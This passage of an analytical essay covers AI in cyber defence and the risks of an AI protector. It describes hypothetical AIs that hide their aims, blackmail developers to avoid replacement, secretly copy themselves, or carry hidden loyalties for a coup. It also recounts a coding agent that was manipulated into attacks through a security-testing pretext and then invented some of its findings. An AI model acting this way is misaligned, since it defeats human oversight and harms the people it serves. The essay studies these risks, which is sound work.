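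| Reversibility | Can people undo it? | Yes, by reading the original reports | They can restore the rule, but not the hours of lost service |

Chismon recommends starting with tasks like the summaries. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, describes the NCSC's safe starting point as a tool that advises a person, works on a limited set of systems and makes changes that are easy to undo.

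The firewall change may also become safe enough to automate if people can reverse it quickly. Let $q$ be the probability that a connection is hostile, $B$ the cost of blocking it if it is harmless, and $D$ the cost of waiting for a person if it is hostile. Assuming that the block works, the AI should act at once when $(1-q)B < qD$, which is to say when

$$q > \frac{B}{B+D}.$$

Suppose waiting costs £50,000 when the connection is hostile, and an outage costs £10,000 an hour. If staff can undo a mistaken block in six minutes, $B$ is £1,000, and the AI should act whenever the chance of an attack, $q$, is above about 2%. If they need ten hours to find out what went wrong, $B$ is £100,000 and $q$ has to be above 67%. But $q$ is hard to know, and defenders who rarely learn whether past blocks were right can't check the AI's estimates of it.

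Chismon wants researchers to find ways to prove that an apparently low-risk action is low-risk. AI might study traffic logs to establish every route by which clients connect, or take a program apart to show every network call it could make. Analysing the program would give a stronger guarantee, because three months of logs could miss a supplier who connects once a year. An organisation that could prove nothing uses a connection could let an agent close it.

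The five tests apply to one action at a time, so an organisation can pass them all and still gradually become dependent on AI. Analysts who have read only AI summaries for three years may no longer notice what a summary leaves out. Their employer could reverse everything its AI did last week and still be unable to go back to working without it.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners published in May, gives similar advice about AI agents in general. According to an NCSC summary that New Business republished, the agencies want organisations to start small, use agents only for low-risk tasks and apply ordinary security controls from the beginning. They worry about agents that have too much access or act faster than people can review. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports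 that they want each agent to have a named owner and only the permissions it needs. They also say an organisation isn't ready to use an agent it can't understand, monitor or contain.

The NCSC added interim advice in August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency warns against relying only on the safeguards inside a model. It recommends blocking an agent's network connections by default where possible, giving it short-lived passwords and being able to halt it immediately. A defender can halt an agent immediately only if somebody can take over its work.

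All this is more cautious than the Five Eyes statement of June, which told company boards that defenders must use AI because their adversaries do. The two positions are compatible, but a director who has read only the June statement might buy AI agents before considering how to limit them.

### Cyber Shield

The NCSC warns against trusting AI agents too soon, but it is also building a national defence based on them. Ministers announced a "national cyber shield" in April 2026. In May the head of GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs, said the shield would use AI agents to protect energy, water, health care, transport and finance. The plan is to have it running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*.

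Britain's planned AI "Cyber Shield" would use pairs of agents: a red agent that probes a system for weaknesses, as an attacker would, and a blue agent that defends it in real time. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the organisations that own the systems would control the agents and set limits on what they may do. Government bodies or regulators might also set limits.

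Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, described six functions the shield needs, which Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists:

- agents that are reliable and explainable enough for people to trust them with real-time changes;
- a secure way for agents from different organisations to work together;
- automated discovery and repair of flaws;
- a way for agents to share what they learn about threats;
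- scans of important British internet addresses;
- rapid national measures, such as blocking malicious web addresses.

Scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not.

This is a compromise between a central protector and Buterin's decentralised defences. A hospital could keep control of its own agents and still benefit when an agent at a bank recognises an attack. But the national measures would do poorly on the test of reach. If the shield mistakenly blocked a popular file-sharing service, thousands of offices would lose access to their documents at once, although officials could quickly unblock the address.

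Several security specialists told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow repairs would hold the project back. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio doubts that defence can work at machine speed while organisations take so long to install patches. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asks who will act on all the flaws that the agents find, and the backlog of repairs from Project Glasswing suggests that his concern is justified.

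Chismon writes that making autonomous defensive actions safe is an unsolved problem, and that organisations "cannot risk just waiting for agentic defence to roll in". An agency can fund research into a technology it thinks is not ready without contradicting itself. The NCSC has since added a chapter on AI to its list of open research problems, and the government has promised £60 million for the first phase of the shield, according to The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*.

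The timetable is the harder problem, because a national shield that takes five years from May 2026 would not arrive until 2031. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the NCSC expects criminals or hostile states to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. Hospitals and power companies would then face such attacks for about three years without the shield, and any that had put off other improvements while waiting for it would be worse prepared.

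### Basics and software that is secure by construction

Toby Murray thinks defenders should assume that attackers have AI as good as their own, but he still puts ordinary security first. He also wants software that is secure by construction, meaning that its design rules out whole kinds of flaw.

The NCSC's records support him on the basics. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting applications open to the internet, sending deceptive messages, misusing valid accounts or getting in through remote-access services, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. techUK adds that none of the AI use the agency saw in real attacks enabled a new type of attack. These findings cover only the attacks the agency knew about, and attackers may use AI differently next year.

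Automated attacks are also older than today's AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) cites the WannaCry ransomware, which in 2017 spread from network to network without human help and reached between 3 and 16 million computers. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months before the attack, and computers with the patch installed were protected however fast WannaCry spread.

Simple measures that do not require AI can also work against AI agents. By November 2026 criminals had adopted ARTEX and similar frameworks, which use groups of agents to attack automatically and cheaply. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that these tools mostly look for easy openings such as default or leaked passwords. The NCSC advises defenders to limit how many requests each account can make, and to plant false credentials where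 no honest user would look. An agent that tries the false credentials reveals itself and wastes its operator's time and money. The NCSC still expects AI to become the best defence against such attacks once the technology matures.

Security by construction means building software so that certain flaws can't occur. It goes further than patching, because an AI model can't find those flaws however fast it searches. Many serious flaws let an attacker write more data into a program's memory than the program has set aside for it, and overwrite something important. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these flaws by checking for them. Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, as the developers of the operating-system kernel seL4 did in 2009.

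According to techUK, the NCSC also thinks that finding and patching every flaw by hand can't keep up with AI, and that automated repair can't make up for insecure foundations. But a proof covers only what the specification describes, and it won't stop an intruder with a stolen password. Most organisations also run old software that would take years to replace.

In the break-even model, these measures reduce losses whether or not the AI is working. Suppose they lower the loss with the old defences ($L_0$) from 100 to 50, the loss while the AI works ($L_1$) from 40 to 30, and the loss if the AI fails after the old defences have lapsed ($L_2$) from 400 to 100. The highest failure rate at which using the AI is still worthwhile then rises from 1 in 6 to 2 in 7. The loss after a failure falls most because a memory-safe program stays memory-safe when the AI stops, and its protection doesn't fade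 without practice as analysts' skills do. Better foundations therefore make it safer to rely on AI, though they also reduce the need for it.

Flake's maxim also applies to this work. Heaton, a consultant who advises small businesses, says the usual obstacles to better defences are a lack of money to replace an old server, no time when staff can install patches, and no permission to change a firewall when nobody knows what might break. Security agencies have recommended the same basic measures for decades, yet attackers still get in through weak passwords, so advice alone will probably not be enough. Making owners liable when their equipment is hacked, as Buterin suggests, would be one way to make organisations act. Britain is trying regulation through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which brings more industries under its security rules.

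## The case against trusting an AI protector

Air filters, secure software and narrow permissions would stop many attacks, but a sufficiently capable AI system might get round all of them. Some people propose using an AI protector against such a system. Critics think that a protector strong enough to stop a dangerous AI would be about as dangerous itself, and that it could still lose, because an attacker needs only one way to win and can ignore the law. They also worry that even if the protector works well, a government that no longer needs people to defend it may stop caring what they want, and a leader who controls the protector could use it to seize power.

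Most of these arguments concern AI systems more capable than today's, so the evidence is indirect and comes mainly from analogies and the history of armies and governments.

### Does a protector need an attacker's abilities?

Developers can choose not to build dangerous AI systems, as people who doubt the dangers of AI sometimes point out, but that choice doesn't protect anyone from a system that somebody else builds. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that aligned AI needs "broadly speaking all the capabilities" of misaligned AI to defend humanity indefinitely against an existential threat from it, without itself harming humanity's potential. An existential threat is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future.

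An AI protector must be able to do as much damage as a rogue AI could with the same money and computers. Their individual skills can differ. The protector might need less hacking skill than its opponent, or more, and it might need extra abilities such as tracking suspects.

The post supports the thesis with analogies. Criminal hackers who change sides can become good security staff, and security staff know enough to write malware, because both jobs require knowing how computer systems work and where they are weak. An occupying army and a guerrilla force fight very different wars, but when a few soldiers from each side meet, they all need to be able to shoot. The author admits that the thesis is not well argued and may be too strong.

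The case against trusting an AI protector is that a weak AI can't protect people from a strong one, and a misaligned protector could cause the catastrophe that people built it to prevent. Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, explains in *What failure looks like* (2019) why developers might find it hard to rule out misalignment. They train AI by trying many variations and keeping those that perform well. A system that seeks influence for itself would also perform well, since good work is an effective way to gain influence. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, they reward systems for seeming trustworthy. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He finds some reassurance in the gradual improvement of AI, because developers may get systems that do roughly the right thing before any are sophisticated enough to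 deceive them.

Using one AI to watch the others may not solve this problem. Christiano, like Nouri, calls such defences "immune systems", and thinks they work only while the watcher understands more than the systems it watches. Once AI systems can outthink people, the watcher has to be an AI too, and its developers face the same difficulty in training it.

The break-even model shows how confident people would need to be in the protector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster causes a loss of 100 and that without a protector a rogue AI has a 10% chance of causing one, so the expected loss $L_0$ is 10. A working protector prevents four in five of these disasters, so $L_1$ is 2. If a misaligned protector always causes a disaster, $L_2$ is 100. Building the protector then reduces the expected loss only if the chance that it is misaligned is below 8/98, or about 8%.

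The chance of a rogue AI and the chance of a misaligned protector are likely to rise together. If developers often fail to align their systems, rogue AI is a serious threat, but the protector may be misaligned too. People would therefore have the least reason to trust a protector when they most needed one. The exception would be if careless developers or criminals produced the rogue systems and a much more careful developer built the protector.

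Several existing defences count against the symmetry thesis because they require far less than the attacker's abilities. One example the post mentions is formally verified software. Engineers use mathematics to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, so they don't need the hacking skills required to search for them.

Simple physical defences can stop threats that the defenders would not know how to create. An air filter removes engineered viruses as well as natural ones, and its makers do not need to know how to design a virus. Border guards with radiation detectors can catch a plutonium smuggler without knowing how to build a bomb. Both defences work because the attacker, however clever, has to get through a bottleneck, such as the air in a room or the supply of a scarce material.

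Screening DNA orders is a harder case. Comparing an order with known pathogens takes modest skill, but an attacker with a newly designed toxin could get past that check. Recognising that an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous requires much of the knowledge needed to design one. The thesis is therefore too strong as a general claim. It is most plausible for the attacks people most want protection from, those that are new or already under way, where the defender has to work out what a capable opponent will do next.

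An AI with dangerous abilities also needs the means to use them. Sienicki and Sienicki list capability, autonomy and access to outside systems as separate conditions for an AI to threaten humanity by itself. A model that could find every flaw in a power grid's software can do little direct harm if it only writes reports for engineers. This is a good reason to keep the most capable systems in advisory roles where possible. That precaution helps less with a protector that has to stop attacks in seconds, because such a system needs both autonomy and access.

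### One weak domain

An AI protector could be perfectly aligned and still lose. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, ask whether defensive AI that does what its operators intend could stop an AI capable of taking over the world. They describe two possible takeovers. In one, an AI hides its aims while spreading through the economy and the armed forces, then strikes once people depend on it. In the other, an AI attacks during or soon after development, using cyberattacks and blackmail, perhaps because its developers are about to replace it.

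Their central claim, the "single domain theorem", is that if an attacker can beat the defence in one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons, and winning there is enough for a takeover, then the defences in every other domain make no difference.

Suppose an attacker can try five independent routes to a takeover, and defenders have a 95% chance of blocking each one. Their chance of blocking all five is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. If they have only a 50% chance of blocking one route, such as a biological attack, their overall chance falls to about 41%. Perfecting the other four defences would raise it only to 50%, so more spending on cyber security would achieve little until the biological defences improved. Barten and Martin think biology currently favours the attacker more strongly than any other domain they consider, though they call their ratings speculative.

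A protector that obeyed its operators would also be handicapped by having to stay within the law, because the operators would be liable for what it did. A rogue AI, by contrast, could copy itself to any server it broke into and hire helpers with stolen money. How much the protector could do would depend on its legal form, as the table shows for the five forms that Barten and Martin consider.

| Legal form | What the AI could do | Where it would have to stop |
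|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems | It would have few powers outside those systems |
| Police | Act against lawbreakers | It would have to wait for a crime, and could act only in its own country |
| Army | Act abroad | It would have to follow the laws of war, and could not normally act against its own citizens |
| Security service | Work in secret at home and abroad | Discovery could escalate a conflict |
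| Sovereign | Do whatever the constitution allowed | It might need its own democratic mandate, which voters could refuse |

An AI that gained power only by persuading people might never break a law, so an AI police force would have no grounds to act. LeCun expects good AI to defeat bad AI, but Barten and Martin point out that the law might not allow the good AI to intervene. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, but that would revive the worry that the protector itself is too powerful.

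The law also gives defenders advantages. They can raise money openly, call on the authorities and expect the public to believe them. A protector's operators can ask a data centre's owner to cut the power, without having to break in and avoid discovery as a rogue AI would. Barten and Martin accept that these advantages might outweigh the handicap.

Buterin answers the weakest-domain argument by saying that strong domains can make up for weak ones. This works when an attack has to pass through more than one domain. In the example above, the biological attack might also require the AI to hack a machine that makes DNA. If cyber defenders block 95% of such attempts, the attack succeeds in 2.5% of cases instead of 50%, and the chance of blocking all five routes rises from 41% to 79%, even with no improvement in biological defences.

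The theorem allows for this, because it applies only where victory in one domain is enough. People can dispute whether any such domain exists. To illustrate the danger, Barten and Martin imagine an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer that controls a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again. But this attack passes through several domains, so defenders could stop it by securing the laboratory, training staff to resist persuasion or keeping the weapon off computer networks. An AI that persuaded a president to hand over power would be a better example of victory in a single domain, because it might need no hacking or weapons.

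Barten and Martin favour a "Swiss cheese" defence, in which several imperfect layers cover one another's gaps. In their invented example, a logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes every alignment test and then secretly copies itself into its partners' systems. Outside monitors notice the unusual traffic and computer use, and people isolate its servers before it can do serious damage. This works partly because Barten and Martin wrote the story that way, but also because the warehouses can run without LogiCore-7. If they could not, their managers would hesitate to disconnect it because of a few odd readings.

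### How people could lose their leverage

Even an AI protector that never turns on anyone or loses to an attacker could leave people with less control over their own lives. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI planning to take it. They call this an existential catastrophe because people who can't command resources or affect decisions may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

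Kulveit and colleagues begin with why governments, economies and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is a large part of why institutions serve people's interests, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

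Relying on people for security restrains a government. If it treats its soldiers or their communities too badly, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual officers can refuse an order. If everything else fails, the public can revolt, so even dictators have to worry about unrest. Dictators also need people to staff their secret police.

Competition could remove these restraints without anyone intending it. A country that relies on people for its defence may fall behind a rival that hands more decisions to AI, so each government has a reason to automate. The Five Eyes agencies' advice to adopt AI reflects a mild form of this pressure. Leaders also have a domestic reason to automate, because AI officials, if they stay under control, take no bribes and build no power bases of their own. Each decision to replace people with AI can make sense to those who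 approve it, and voters may welcome the lower crime that follows.

Once AI does most of the policing and fighting, a government no longer has to keep its soldiers loyal, and surveillance may let it stop a protest before it starts. If AI companies also pay most of the taxes, the government has less reason to care whether its people are educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can take less notice of their citizens.

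People might not notice their protection getting worse. Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* that AI will be much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. A police force can count complaints and reported crimes, but safety is harder to measure. An automated force that aims to reduce these counts may begin by preventing crime, but later find it more effective to hide its failures, suppress complaints and give citizens a false sense of security. For a while, people can notice the problem and choose better measures. As the system grows more complex, this work becomes too hard for them, and the AI systems that take it over also pursue something measurable.

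Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why other institutions may fail to step in. Influence between institutions can serve any purpose, so a company that profits from automation can use its wealth to shape the law. All institutions face similar incentives to replace people. And using one institution to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the state can tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people then depend on the state for money, and the state no longer needs their taxes. Similarly, a parliament that couldn't follow an AI protector's decisions might use a second AI to audit them, and would then depend on the auditor.

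In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, life is safe and prosperous and elections continue, but the results have little effect on what the government does. In the more extreme one, the state treats people as an inconvenience or a threat. Christiano thinks the loss of control could become obvious quite suddenly. Military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens, then discover that their emergency response runs through the same automated systems. He thinks people could recover from a widespread failure only if they had already made a large effort to depend less on such systems.

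This argument has weak points. Depending less on citizens does not always make a government worse. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. That suggests countries should settle who controls a protector before they come to depend on it. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that delegating work to AI does not in itself disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain control.

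*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, also assume that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stopped while armies still needed many people, those people would keep some of their leverage. But the interruption would not restore any leverage they had already lost, and a government can reduce its dependence on soldiers long before machines can replace all of them.

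Whether governments keep limits on military AI depends largely on how strong the competition is. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to evade any limit on AI that seriously disadvantages them, and to try harder as the disadvantage grows. Yet democracies keep civilian control and military courts, which can slow an army down, even though some of their rivals do not. A requirement for people to command important parts of an automated force could survive in the same way if the disadvantage in war was small, but few governments would keep it if it meant certain defeat.

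### Taking power without soldiers

The loss of leverage could happen without anyone intending it, but it would also make a coup much easier. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to him, pass the army's security tests and later carry out his coup. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use its advantage in hacking, planning and weapons design to gain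 power step by step.

Ordinary alignment offers no protection against a leader who plans to stay in office illegally, because an AI protector that does exactly what its operators intend would help carry out the plan. The plotters would also be taking a risk, since they would have to put an AI in command of their forces with few people left to restrain it, and the AI could end up taking power from them.

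Replacing military commanders with copies of one AI model could make a coup easier. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model take their place and all respond alike, the chance is 90%. Real commanders influence one another, so the difference would be smaller. Even so, a plotter who has to persuade many people cannot be sure that none of them will refuse or warn somebody.

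The same uniformity could work in favour of democracy. If developers successfully trained the model to refuse illegal orders, all 20 copies would refuse them. Human soldiers, who have carried out or attempted hundreds of coups since 1950, are a less reliable safeguard. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend strict rules against using AI to stage coups, audits for secret loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would force a plotter to corrupt more than one model.

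A president who can retrain the protector without anyone else's approval can stop it from refusing to help with a coup. But if nobody can retrain it, nobody can correct it when it wrongly refuses a lawful order. A compromise would be to require several institutions, such as the legislature, the courts and the military command, to approve any change to the model or its instructions. Approval would take longer, but the protector could keep responding to attacks under the old rules in the meantime. This would help only if the institutions stayed independent of one another and could tell what a proposed change would do.

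### Preventing the threat instead

Many of these critics would rather slow or prevent the development of dangerous AI than build something powerful enough to fight it. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop AI development altogether. Barten and Martin note that governments could already block AI projects before deployment, without using any AI. Governments lack the political support to do this, they argue, because too few people understand the danger. They also want research into a reliable "pause button" that could halt AI development worldwide, since no workable policy for one exists.

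Successful restraint would be the clearest exception to the symmetry thesis, because an inspector can close a laboratory without any of the abilities of the AI that the laboratory might have produced. In the break-even model, successful restraint lowers $L_0$, the loss people would suffer without a protector, so they have less reason to accept the risks of building one.

Restraint by one country alone may achieve little. Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues agree that limits on AI depend on international coordination, and worry that the most powerful economies could end up in the countries where people have the least influence. They regard limits mostly as stopgaps while people look for something better.

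Past arms control suggests that rivals can agree on limits even when they distrust each other. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear treaties limited missile defences, reduced the number of warheads and eliminated a whole class of missiles. The treaties worked partly because each side could check on the other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart without opening the missile, by measuring the neutrons from the warheads.

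Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, write that researchers can't yet examine an AI model and produce evidence of its dangers that all experts would accept. Drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, they add that private companies lead the development of AI, small laboratories can advance it, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They are concerned with military AI in the near future, and suspect it may be too early for binding limits. For now they see more promise in confidence-building measures, in which rival countries tell each other more about their military AI research.

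The comparison with missiles may be too pessimistic in one respect, because a treaty could limit the computing power developers may use without relying on reading a model's intentions. The most capable models still require large data centres, which inspectors can find and whose electricity use they can measure. Buterin's chip controls depend on the same need for computing power, but that need will shrink as chips and training methods improve. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether a permitted data centre was training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers.

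Enforcement is a separate problem. Suppose a government would gain $G$ from secretly breaking a treaty and would lose $C$ if inspectors caught it. If $d$ is the probability that they do, the treaty deters cheating when $(1-d)G < dC$, or

$$d > \frac{G}{G+C}.$$

If $G$ is 10 and $C$ is 30, inspectors need to catch just over 25% of violations. But if a secret AI project might bring lasting military superiority, and that raises $G$ to 270, they need to catch more than 90%. Inspections therefore have to catch a larger share of violations when an AI could give its owner more power.

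States might also enforce limits without a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. States would again have to detect the rival's project in time, and the rival might treat the sabotage as an act of war. Preventing every small group from building dangerous AI would be harder still. If the necessary computing power became cheap, enforcement could come to require AI surveillance like that in Bostrom's Panopticon. Critics would then have to accept something very similar to the AI protector they reject.

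Restraint is more likely if governments believe the critics' warnings about alignment. A leader who expects to lose control of a secretly built system has much less to gain from cheating than one who expects it to bring victory, so $G$ is smaller and even imperfect inspections may be enough to deter cheating.

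## Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers

If governments can't keep capable AI away from attackers, the case for relying on it in defence depends partly on which side gains more from it. The best evidence comes from cyber security, because software companies publish the flaws they repair and several organisations list the flaws that attackers use. So far AI has helped defenders find flaws much faster than they can repair them. The wave of attacks that many experts feared had not come by late 2026, although attackers were using more flaws than in 2025.

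### From finding a flaw to closing it

AI speeds up both attackers and defenders, but attackers have less to do. To close a flaw, defenders have to find it, confirm that it is real and serious, write a repair (a patch) that breaks nothing else, and install the patch on every machine that runs the software.

| Step | How AI helps defenders | How AI helps attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | It searches millions of lines of code | It does the same for them |
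| Confirming | It reproduces the flaw, though people still judge how serious it is | It tries the attack and sees whether it works |
| Repairing | It drafts a patch for engineers to review | It compares the patched program with the old one to locate the flaw |
| Installing | It tests the patch, but can't approve the downtime | It looks for machines that still lack the patch |

A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker knows about it, and an *n-day* is one that the maker has disclosed and usually patched. Every patch gives attackers information about the flaw it fixes, so publishing one starts a race between attackers trying to exploit the flaw and users installing the patch.

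Faster discovery can leave defenders worse off if repair doesn't speed up too. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a free program can spend 100 hours a week on security. Checking a report takes them one hour and repairing a flaw takes four. If they get 20 genuine reports a week, they can repair every flaw. If AI triples the number of genuine reports, checking takes 60 hours and leaves time for only ten repairs, so the backlog grows by 50 flaws a week.

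| Situation | Flaws found per week | Hours spent checking | Flaws repaired per week | Growth of backlog per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| AI finds flaws | 60 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| AI also drafts patches, cutting a repair to one hour | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| AI also halves the time for checking | 60 | 30 | 60 | 0 |

If maintainers have $H$ hours a week and each reported flaw takes $c$ hours to confirm and $m$ hours to fix, the backlog grows once they receive more than $H/(c+m)$ reports a week. They could ignore any reports beyond that number, but then they might miss the most dangerous flaws.

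The flaws in a long backlog existed before anyone reported them, so the backlog is dangerous only if attackers find them too. This seems to have been rare in the past. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan, cites a RAND finding that zero-day attack programs stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their discovery. If attackers and defenders now search with similar models, they will probably find more of the same flaws. Each repair would then be more likely to remove a flaw that attackers had also found, and delaying repairs would be riskier.

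### What defenders have achieved

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the best controlled test. In its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, seven teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%.

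Because the organisers knew where the planted flaws were, they could also measure what the systems missed, which nobody can do with ordinary software. But the totals combine the work of seven systems, so a defender with only one of them should expect less. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that they wrote 11 patches for these, all in Java programs. They patched none of the six they found in C, the language of most operating systems.

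In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw, known only to attackers, in SQLite, a widely used database program. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the developers patched it before anyone could exploit it, and that Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attempt. This is a single case, reported by the company that built the agent, but it shows that AI can help defenders fix flaws that attackers have already found.

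The largest counts of flaws found with AI come from Project Glasswing and its model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. After a month, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity.

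Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where patching fell far behind discovery. By 22 May 2026 it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75, leaving 455. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, which brought the backlog to 1,282 serious flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

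In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found it suspicious that developers had patched so few of the reported flaws, and complained that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to check its claims. Anthropic said that most reports were still within the 90 days developers normally get before a flaw becomes public, and that it was withholding details to protect users.

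That explanation became weaker as the months passed. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, a difference Garrity could not reconcile. Most of the findings had never reached a maintainer, so the low number of fixes partly reflects a backlog of findings waiting to be checked. Claude had also overrated the severity of many findings. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had called 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers agreed with such a rating for only 51.3%. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells help with deciding which flaws to fix first, so it benefits if customers think most can wait.

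Repair can speed up a great deal when one organisation controls the code and pays people to maintain it. Anthropic reports that customers used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that they were this fast mostly because they were fixing their own software. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that Google released 3,686 security fixes for Chrome on computers between January and October 2026, up from 270 during the whole previous year. Microsoft's total rose from 1,209 to 4,265, counting only flaws that users must install an update to close.

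A patch protects a machine only after it is installed. Half of Windows workstations get a patch within about two weeks, according to Microsoft data reported in Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*. Windows servers take more than a month, and some network appliances take more than a year. An American official says in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* that the average in health care is 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. If AI saved two weeks by writing the patch immediately, it would shorten a hospital's 491-day wait by only about 3%.

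### What attackers have achieved

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it named GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators got Anthropic's coding agent to carry out attacks by presenting them as security testing for a defender. The agent then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, including exploring networks, stealing passwords and sorting stolen data.

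The campaign broke into only a few of its targets. Its tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs, but the amount of work the agent did by itself was new. The agent exaggerated some findings and invented others, so the operators had to check them. Chismon's point that attackers can easily tell whether an attack has worked is broadly right, but they still have to check an unreliable agent's reports.

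British government tests show how fast the agents are improving. In March 2026 the NCSC reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, while the best ones eighteen months earlier had made almost no progress. By May, according to Anthropic, the AI Security Institute had found that Mythos Preview could complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

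In July the institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. It did worse at turning flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. It gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models averaged 20.

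A well-run company faces less danger than these results suggest. The simulated network was weakly defended, the testers had switched off the closed models' usual safeguards, and the NCSC had found that AI attacks tend to be easy to detect. But attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model like Kimi K3, and even a one-in-ten success rate is enough for someone who can cheaply try again.

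Criminals have also begun to use AI to find new flaws. In 2026, Google reported that a criminal group had used an AI model to build an attack on a flaw that ordinary scanning tools had missed, according to The Next Web. Google's warning to the software's maker may have prevented a planned mass attack.

### Have attacks increased?

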